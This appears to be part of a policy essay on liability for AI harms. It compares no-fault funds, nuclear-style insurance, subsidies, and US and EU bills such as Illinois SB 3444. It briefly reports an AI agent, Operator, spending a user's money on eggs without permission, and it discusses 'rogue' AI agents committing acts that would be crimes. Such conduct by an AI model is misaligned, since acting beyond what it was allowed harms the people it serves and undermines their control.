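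Fletcher bases this on an equal right to security. Society may need some people to bear more risk than others and can let the risky activity continue, but it should compensate those who are hurt by more than their fair share of risk. He contrasts this with the view that victims must bear their own losses from any reasonable risk because the risk benefits the group as a whole. Supporters of bare immunity extend that second view to injuries from unreasonable risks.

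Pike has a strong claim under Fletcher's principle, because a pedestrian poses almost no danger to a taxi and none to the company that owns it. Human motorists have a weaker claim. A driverless taxi that crashes less often than they do puts them at less risk than they put its passengers, so the company should not have to pay them for a crash it took reasonable care to avoid. It should still pay if it was careless, because Fletcher treats carelessness as a risk beyond what drivers ordinarily impose on each other. For motorists, his principle is therefore close to existing negligence law.

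In *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, Slavny (2024) finds no compelling moral reason for the principle and thinks it matters more who could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the activity. Both considerations also favor Pike, because the company could have installed its fix and it collects the fares.

Pike also differs from a child injured by a vaccine in how she benefits. The vaccine protects the child who receives it, and the parents usually accept a small risk for that protection. Pike was not riding in the taxi, and nobody asked her to accept the risk. But she does benefit somewhat from the fleet, because streets with fewer drunk and distracted drivers are safer for pedestrians.

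### Does everyone gain in advance?

Defenders of immunity can base a reply on that shared benefit. Suppose human drivers kill 100 of a city's million residents each year, and the driverless taxis that replace them would kill 10. Each resident's yearly risk of death falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Before the accident, Pike would have been wise to accept the taxis even if it meant giving up her right to sue. On this view, she took a reasonable risk and was unlucky.

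The reply works only if the risk falls for every group of residents. The 100 deaths might be 80 people in cars, 15 pedestrians and 5 cyclists. If the taxis instead killed one person in a car, one pedestrian and eight cyclists, total deaths would fall by 90%, but cyclists would be 60% more likely to die than before. They would have no reason to accept the bargain. Early airbags had a similar problem, since most of the people they saved were drivers and most of those they killed were children.

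Giving up lawsuits must also be necessary for the residents to get the taxis. If the company would run them anyway, immunity makes nobody safer.

Even if the company does need some relief, the residents would probably want compensation in return. Paying $2 million to each of the ten families would cost $20 million a year, or $20 per resident. Each resident would get a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $2 million payment, which is worth $20 on average. People routinely buy life insurance on worse terms, because insurers have expenses to cover. So the argument that everyone gains in advance is a good reason to allow the fleet, but it favors a compensation fund over immunity alone.

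The argument is much weaker for chatbots. Most users are at little risk of suicide, so the gains and losses fall mainly on a vulnerable minority. Those users might accept the risk if chatbots clearly prevented more suicides among people like them than they caused, but nobody has shown that. A fourteen-year-old like Megan Garcia's son is also too young to accept such a risk.

### Funds proposed for AI

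Fletcher would excuse some defendants who could not have known about a danger, but he suggests their victims might deserve priority in a social insurance scheme. A no-fault fund could give that priority to people injured by AI in ways no developer could have predicted.

In his 2025 report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel considers such a fund for harm done by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The administrators would only check that the harm happened and belonged to a category the fund covers. He suggests starting with a narrow trial, such as one covering unauthorized payments above a minimum amount made by financial agents. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. A fund would probably exclude a loss that small, but the same failure could cost someone much more.

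Haykel sees three main problems. Nobody has enough data on agents' failures to set the right charges, so he recommends a federal system for reporting incidents. If joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid paying for riskier competitors. Developers may also take less care if a common fund pays for their mistakes.

He also describes arrangements that keep some liability. No-fault car insurance, which twelve states have, still allows lawsuits over severe injuries. The federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund could pay Pike within months and then pursue the taxi company over its delayed fix. This seems fairer than bare immunity, because the victim avoids a long lawsuit and the company still has to pay for its carelessness. Another of Haykel's options is to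 grant immunity only to developers that pass outside audits and join a compensation fund.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Medical Liability (Part II)*, Thomas proposes a fund for patients harmed by medical algorithms, modeled on the childhood vaccine program. Each time a doctor used an algorithm, a small percentage of the patient's bill would go into the fund. Thomas worries that strict liability would drive developers away, because even an algorithm that matches expert dermatologists at recognizing skin cancer makes many mistakes. Like the vaccine program, the fund would need a list of covered injuries, but it would have to update the list as the algorithms changed.

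A harder problem is deciding which patients the algorithm has harmed. Suppose the algorithm misses 50 of every 1,000 skin cancers and dermatologists would miss 80. If the fund pays all 50 patients, it compensates some whose cancer a dermatologist would also have missed, and developers pay for illness as well as for their own errors. If it pays only those a dermatologist would have diagnosed, each claim requires expert evidence that a dermatologist would have caught the cancer, much like a lawsuit. Vaccine injuries are easier to identify because the child was usually healthy beforehand.

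*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) recommends a state-backed fund for "regulatory sandboxes," in which companies test new technology under supervision, with temporary exemptions from some rules. A fund is easier to justify in a sandbox because the government has approved the experiment and knows which companies are taking part.

### How a levy could work

Driverless taxis are the easiest kind of AI to cover with a fund, since crashes are visible and companies record their mileage. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each run taxis for 2.5 billion miles a year. Their combined costs might look like this:

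| Item | Payment for each | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | $2 million | $20 million |
| 50 serious injuries | $600,000 | $30 million |
| 3,000 minor injuries | $10,000 | $30 million |
| Running the fund | | $20 million |

The fund needs $100 million to cover 5 billion miles, so it must charge 2 cents a mile, or 10 cents for a five-mile ride. It pays for every death, whether or not anyone was careless. If carelessness caused three of the ten deaths and courts awarded $10 million for each, the lawsuits would cost $30 million. The fund would pay all ten families a total of $20 million, but each would receive much less than the $10 million awarded to a successful plaintiff.

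At 2 cents a mile, each company pays $50 million. But suppose Alder's taxis cause only $16 million of the harm the fund pays for, and Birch's cause $64 million. Birch could halve its share with better sensors costing $20 million a year. That would save the fund $32 million, so the sensors are worth buying. Whether Birch buys them depends on how the fund charges:

| Arrangement | Birch's yearly cost without the sensors | Birch's yearly cost with the sensors | What Birch does |
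|---|---|---|---|
| Bare immunity | $0 | $20 million | Leaves them out |
| Same charge per mile for both companies | $50 million | $54 million | Leaves them out |
| Charge based on each company's record | $74 million | $62 million | Installs them |

Under the equal charge, Birch pays for the sensors but gets only half the savings, because the charge falls for Alder too. With ten companies of the same size, it would get only a tenth. If each company instead pays for the harm its own taxis do, plus half the running costs, Birch keeps all the savings. Alder's charge falls to about 1 cent a mile and Birch's rises to about 3 cents, so Alder, the safer company, can offer lower fares.

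Deaths are too rare for a single year's count to be a good measure of a company's record. Alder might have two deaths one year and four the next by chance, so the fund should average several years and count injuries too. A new company could start at the average rate.

The charge for a death also has to be high enough to give companies a reason to pay for safeguards. If the charge were $2 million, a company would still turn down a safeguard that costs $5 million for each life it saves. The fund could pay families more, or charge the company more than it pays the family and spend the difference on road safety. Legislators could also let victims sue a company that deliberately hides a defect, as Takata did with its airbags.

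### Insurance for disasters

A levy suits frequent accidents of limited size. To cover a disaster that could bankrupt the developer, a legislature could require the developer to buy insurance before releasing its product. Victims could then collect from the insurer, which would have a reason to inspect the developer.

Congress took a version of this approach to nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of protection. Each power plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The two layers provide about $15.5 billion, and a 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. After a severe release of radiation, owners must give up most of their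 legal defenses, so victims don't have to prove negligence.

In return, the Act caps the industry's liability at that total. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything more, and the Act does not say where the money would come from. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. For a similar accident in the United States, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion. Collecting the full amount could take more than six years, because no owner has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year per reactor.

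The scheme has worked well for smaller accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how well it would work.

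*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying this model to the developers of the most advanced AI systems. A developer would be strictly liable for a catastrophe up to a cap, nobody else could be sued for it, and the developer would have to carry insurance. Trout argues that developers who underestimate the danger are likely to move fastest, and that paying premiums would force them to face the cost in advance. He accepts a cap partly to keep premiums affordable, because advanced AI may benefit people who don't pay for it. He also thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

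Trout expects insurers to act almost like regulators, as they have in nuclear power. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and the industry has its own inspection body, which once helped force out a utility's top executives by passing its warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). But these inspectors work alongside the NRC, a government agency that licenses every reactor. AI insurers would have no such agency, and much less experience recognizing dangerous systems.

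AI disasters may also be harder to identify than nuclear ones. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident." Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but investigators might argue for years about whether an AI model made a cyberattack possible. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making the other leading AI companies pay whatever the responsible company cannot. Each would then have a reason to watch its competitors and share safety tools with them. The responsible company would generally have to exhaust its own money first, to keep it careful. The others' shares would depend on how risky they were, estimated from figures such as their computing power and AI revenue. Those figures measure a company's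 size better than its safety, so a large, careful developer might pay more than a small, reckless one.

Even the whole industry together could not pay for the worst cases. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about a thousand times the nuclear pool. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, therefore proposes that the government cover such risks and charge developers a compulsory fee based on experts' estimates of the danger. The fees would help fund safety research before a disaster, so some of the money would be useful even if the estimates were poor.

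### Paying for the benefit

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its cap on liability a hidden subsidy for nuclear power. Immunity for AI developers would also be a hidden subsidy, and injured people would pay most of it. If a technology saves the lives of people its maker cannot charge, the government could pay the maker openly instead of granting immunity.

A driverless taxi company might cancel its launch because it would owe $100 million a year for causing 10 deaths but earn only $60 million from preventing 100. Immunity would let it launch, but the ten families would lose the $100 million. A subsidy of $40 million a year would cover the company's shortfall, and the families would keep their compensation. The public would pay about $444,000 for each net life saved. The company would still owe damages for every death, so it would have the same financial reason to be careful.

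This is fairer than immunity because the people who pay are roughly the people who benefit. It may also save the country money. KOZE reports that each road death costs society $1.6 million in lost productivity, legal costs and other economic losses, so 90 fewer deaths would save $144 million.

Spread over 5 billion miles, a $40 million subsidy comes to 0.8 cents a mile, but paying by the mile would also reward trips that replace bus rides and save no lives. Paying for each death prevented would avoid that, although it requires a credible count of those deaths, which Waymo is close to having and chatbot companies lack. The government might also pay companies that would have launched anyway, as Waymo did, so a company asking for a subsidy or immunity should have to show that liability is stopping it from expanding.

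Legislators may still find immunity easier to pass, because a subsidy appears in the budget and Pike's $690,000 does not.

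## What would the AI liability bills now proposed do?

In 2026 Illinois legislators considered a bill to make AI developers immune from lawsuits over the worst disasters their models could cause, with no fund to compensate victims. The bill stalled, and most of the newer proposals in Congress would make developers easier to sue. None of the proposed immunities would require a developer to show that its product saves lives.

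### Illinois SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill covers companies that train "frontier models," meaning models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

These developers would not be liable for "critical harms." A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or "materially enables." The harm must result either from someone using the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a human did it.

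The bill would not affect Joan Pike's claim against the taxi company or Megan Garcia's against Character.AI, because each concerns a single victim. Strangely, it would protect developers only when the harm is enormous. If an AI agent killed 99 people and injured nobody else, ordinary law would apply and the developer could owe $990 million, at $10 million a death, but the developer could owe nothing if the agent killed 100.

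A developer would lose the immunity if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so a developer that was merely careless would keep its protection. The developer would also have to publish two documents:

- a safety and security protocol, summarizing how it tests for critical harms, which results would make it act, how it protects its models from theft and how it would watch for harm after release
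- a transparency report for each new model, summarizing the test results and what the developer did about them

The bill sets no minimum standard for either document. The protocol must explain "whether and how" outsiders will assess the risks, so a developer could comply by saying that none will. The developer could also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information. It would have to follow its protocol before releasing the model, but its immunity would not depend on following the protocol after release, when most misuse would happen. A developer would need neither document for a new model if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

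A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety and security requirements for AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models. Both routes involve more outside scrutiny, but neither would be required.

The Illinois Senate extended the deadline for SB3444 three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). BillTrack50 (2026) still lists it as in committee. The bill will expire when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless legislators revive it.

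### OpenAI's support and retreat

OpenAI testified for the bill in the spring. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said that such laws reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and help avoid a patchwork of state rules (Tangermann, in *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths*). Radice did not argue that AI prevents more deaths than it causes. Wanting uniform rules does not explain why those rules should include immunity, and Frazier's argument about state laws has the same gap.

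Opponents of SB 3444 mainly objected that developers would have to do little in return. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time." Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, said there was no reason for existing AI companies to face less liability. Anthropic also opposed the bill. Its representative Cesar Fernandez said transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," according to Fortune (2026).

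In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony to the Illinois Senate in which the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer said OpenAI did not support the liability safe harbor. She said it had backed the bill as a step toward national standards and had been "silent" on the safe harbor, which some people took as an endorsement.

That explanation does not fit the text of SB 3444 very well. The bill makes publishing a protocol and a report a condition of immunity but does not otherwise require anyone to publish them, so without the immunity almost nothing would be left of the bill. Its sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI."

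OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which would require the largest developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to write a safety framework, follow it and pay for outside audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written while the bill awaited the governor's signature, gives a start date of January 1, 2027, with reports and audits due from 2028. The state attorney general would enforce the bill, and injured people would get no new right to sue. But an audit showing that a developer ignored its own framework could be useful evidence in an ordinary negligence case.

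### Narrower shields

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect an AI developer from liability when a "learned professional," such as a doctor or lawyer, makes an error while using the developer's product for a patient or client. According to PYMNTS, the developer would first have to publish its main design specifications and a model card, which describes what the model can do and how it was tested. The bill would override state law on such claims, but the text on congress.wiki would still allow claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

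Suppose an AI system misses a tumor on a scan and the radiologist relies on it. If a careful radiologist would have noticed the tumor, the patient can still recover from the radiologist's malpractice insurer. If most careful radiologists would have trusted the system, the radiologist was not negligent, and the patient gets nothing, even if the developer tested the system badly. This gap would grow as AI improves, because trusting it would more often be reasonable.

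The RISE Act's conditions are still better than SB 3444's in one respect, because a doctor can use a published list of a model's weaknesses to avoid mistakes, while a transparency report could not help a commuter killed in a chemical attack. The RISE Act will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

Dean Ball has proposed that a privately certified developer be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and to audit and certify the developers that chose to join. A private body could withdraw a developer's certificate, and the government could withdraw the license of a body that ignored violations.

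This bargain demands much more of developers than SB 3444 does, because it requires regular audits. The main danger is that the private bodies would compete for developers' business by relaxing their standards. The threat of losing a license would discourage that only if the commission had enough expertise to notice. Victims would also have to seek compensation from whoever misused the model, often a criminal with little money.

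No bill now before Congress contains the whole plan, but Connecticut's legislature passed a measure in 2026 to create a voluntary pilot program of independent organizations that assess AI systems, Transformer reports. Ball has also drafted a federal statute that relies more on lawsuits, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). Its stated aims are to "clarify and reinforce the common law" and to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state regulation through a three-year "national learning period."

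A proposal to limit lawsuits against ride-share companies has advanced further. On May 22, 2026, the House transportation committee approved an amendment by Representative Vince Fong to H.R. 8870, a highway funding bill worth roughly $580 billion. The amendment would, in some circumstances, stop people from suing companies such as Uber for owning or running a network that drivers use. It would override state laws that hold a company liable for its drivers' crashes. The committee then passed the bill 62–2 and sent it to the full House (Walford 2026, *Ralph Nader to Uber*). This bill too will expire in January unless Congress passes it.

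Fong says that government-mandated insurance takes about a third of a ride-share fare in California and nearly half in Los Angeles. On a $30 ride, a third would be $10. Part of that $10 compensates people hurt in crashes, so cutting it to lower fares could leave them with less. Ralph Nader, whose 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* helped bring about federal car safety standards, condemned the amendment in an open letter to Uber. He argued that when companies escape accountability for dangerous products, the public suffers preventable deaths and injuries.

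Under the amendment, which concerns app-based drivers, someone hit by an Uber driver could still sue the driver and claim on the driver's insurance. But if Congress later gave the same protection to companies running driverless fleets, people like Pike might have nobody to sue, since there would be no driver.

### Making developers easier to sue

By autumn 2026, the Trump administration was defending liability as an alternative to regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate," according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). That position fits poorly with a federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum, under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools.

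It also assumes that existing law makes somebody liable. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is difficult to apply to an AI agent acting on its own. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would be liable under current law. Responsibility is also hard to divide, because an agent's behavior depends on both the company that built it and the business that uses it. Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that there are few precedents for deciding which of them should pay.

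Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. The liability would be both civil and criminal and would extend to operators of AI agents, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

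On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would hold developers responsible for harm done by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says it would make it easier for third parties to sue. For example, an agent working for someone else might destroy the records of a shopkeeper who has no contract with the agent's developer. Trahan called the text a discussion draft, a stage before formal introduction.

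The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite, and make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. It counts any of the following as a catastrophe:

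- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

The model bill and SB 3444 both set a threshold at 100 deaths. Reaching it could free the developer from liability under SB 3444, but would make the developer liable without any proof of carelessness under the model bill.

The Institute would also let victims add up deaths from one developer's models over twelve months. If a frontier chatbot caused 100 suicides in a year, the developer would be strictly liable for all of them, even if the chatbot had prevented 1,000. A family would struggle to use this rule because proving that a chatbot caused one death is already hard, and the family would have to prove at least 99 others.

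The bill would also bar a developer from arguing in its defense that its model acted on its own or in an unexpected way, from making customers agree in advance to cover its losses, and from forcing victims into private arbitration. A developer that releases its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run and modify the model, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. If several developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any one of them, which could then seek a share from the others. Businesses that only use the model would not be liable under the bill, though other laws would still apply to them.

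*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence. This is a fair point, but victims can demand internal documents in a lawsuit, and a rule requiring developers to keep and disclose test records would make that easier. The Institute's other main argument, that some danger remains even when developers take care, supports strict liability more directly. The bill does not require developers to carry insurance, so victims entitled to full damages could collect only what the developer could pay.

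### A federal duty of care

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a different kind of federal bill. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in mid-September that the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

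The draft would also override state AI laws, and its effect on victims depends on details the negotiators had not made public. If injured people could sue over a breach of the new duty, the bill would create something close to a national negligence rule. If only the government could enforce the duty, and courts read the override to cover state tort claims, victims could have less legal recourse than they have today. *Geier*, the airbag case, shows that courts may block a lawsuit that conflicts with a federal safety policy even when the statute preserves ordinary claims.

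Anthropic has proposed its own bill, which would let the government block a model's release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage (Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). On October 7, the day Trahan released her draft, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published another framework for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

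### Europe's new directive

The European Union already revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024. The new version treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American state courts have left that question open. It applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It does not let businesses claim for their own losses.

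Two provisions help claimants who cannot examine how an AI system works. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume that the system was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer may then try to disprove it.

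Under the directive, developers remain responsible for defects in updates they control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. If a criminal exploits a defect, the criminal's role does not reduce what the developer owes the victim. But a developer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This makes the directive less strict than the Future of Life Institute's bill, which has no such defense. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

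### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Harms covered | Conditions | Who would pay victims | Must the developer prove lives saved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | Publish a protocol and a report; no intent or recklessness | Nobody, unless the attacker has money | No |
| RISE Act | Errors by professionals using AI | Publish a model card and design specifications | The professional, if careless | No |
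| Ball's certification plan | Other people's misuse of a model | Pass a private body's audits; no gross negligence | The person who misused it | No |
| Ride-share amendment | Crashes by app-based drivers | Applies only in some circumstances | The driver or the driver's insurer | No |
| CLAIM Act | Harm by AI agents | Reasonable care is no defense | The developer | No |
| Senate draft | Catastrophic risks | Design to prevent them; government may block release | Not yet public | None reported |
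| Future of Life Institute's bill | Catastrophes, as defined above | Reasonable care is no defense | The developer | No |
| EU directive | Injury, private property damage and data loss from defective products | Liable only if the product is defective | The developer or, if it is outside the EU, often the importer | No |

None of the four American shields includes a no-fault fund. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set one up for victims who cannot collect because the responsible company is bankrupt or nobody is liable.

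### One attack under three rules

Suppose a man persuades an AI model to help him make a chemical weapon and kills 120 people in Chicago. The developer's staff had proposed a filter for dangerous chemistry questions. It would have cost $15 million a year, including the cost of annoying customers, and cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 4% to 1%. Managers postponed it. The developer had published and followed a safety protocol that did not mention the filter.

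If each death counts as a $10 million loss, the attack does $1.2 billion of harm. The filter would have prevented an average of $36 million of harm a year, so it was well worth its cost. Using the same model of safety spending as before, the developer's expected yearly costs would be:

| Rule | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | $0 | $15 million |
| Negligence | $48 million | $15 million |
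| Strict liability | $48 million | $27 million |

Under SB 3444, the families would have to show that the managers were reckless. They would point out that staff had warned of the danger, and the developer would answer that it had taken other precautions and thought an attack unlikely. If the court found the managers careless but not reckless, the families would get nothing from the developer.

The threat of lawsuits would give a developer that expected this outcome no financial reason to install the filter. The developer would have a reason to promise little in its protocol, because it could lose the immunity by breaking a promise before release. It might also discourage staff from putting their worries in writing, since those messages would be the best evidence of recklessness. Bad publicity and the fear of new regulation would counter these incentives.

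The families would have a better chance under existing negligence law or the AI LEAD Act. The act, a Senate bill, would make a developer liable if it "failed to exercise reasonable care" in designing its product, according to congress.wiki. The families could show that the filter cost less than the harm it would have prevented, and that it had a 75% chance of stopping the attack, above the 50% threshold that civil courts usually apply.

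The developer would reply that the attacker caused the deaths, not the missing filter. Courts often reject that defense when the crime was foreseeable, and here the developer's staff had foreseen it, but the defense would still sometimes succeed. The developer would save money by adding the filter if it expected to lose at least 31% of such cases, since 31% of $48 million is about $15 million.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the families would only have to prove that the model caused the deaths. The developer would install the filter, as it would under negligence, but it would still expect to pay $12 million a year for attacks that the filter failed to stop. It would therefore look for further precautions, including ones that no court would think to demand. For example, a second check that cost $5 million a year and halved the remaining risk would reduce its expected payments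 by $6 million a year.

Strict liability could also lead the developer to offer less. If detailed chemistry help earned it only $8 million a year, it might withdraw the service or restrict it to verified chemists. That would be the right decision if the service were worth only $8 million, but not if it also sped up drug research worth $50 million a year to patients who pay the developer nothing. The potential loss of such benefits is the most reasonable objection to the Institute's bill, but it supports negligence or a subsidy more strongly than it supports SB 3444.

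The largest developers could pay $1.2 billion, but an attack that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of harm, more than any developer could pay. For such attacks, the Senate draft's power to block a model could matter more than any of the three liability rules. Officials who tested the model before its release might have insisted on the filter. Under Anthropic's threshold, they would first have to decide whether a 4% yearly chance of an attack counts as an imminent risk.
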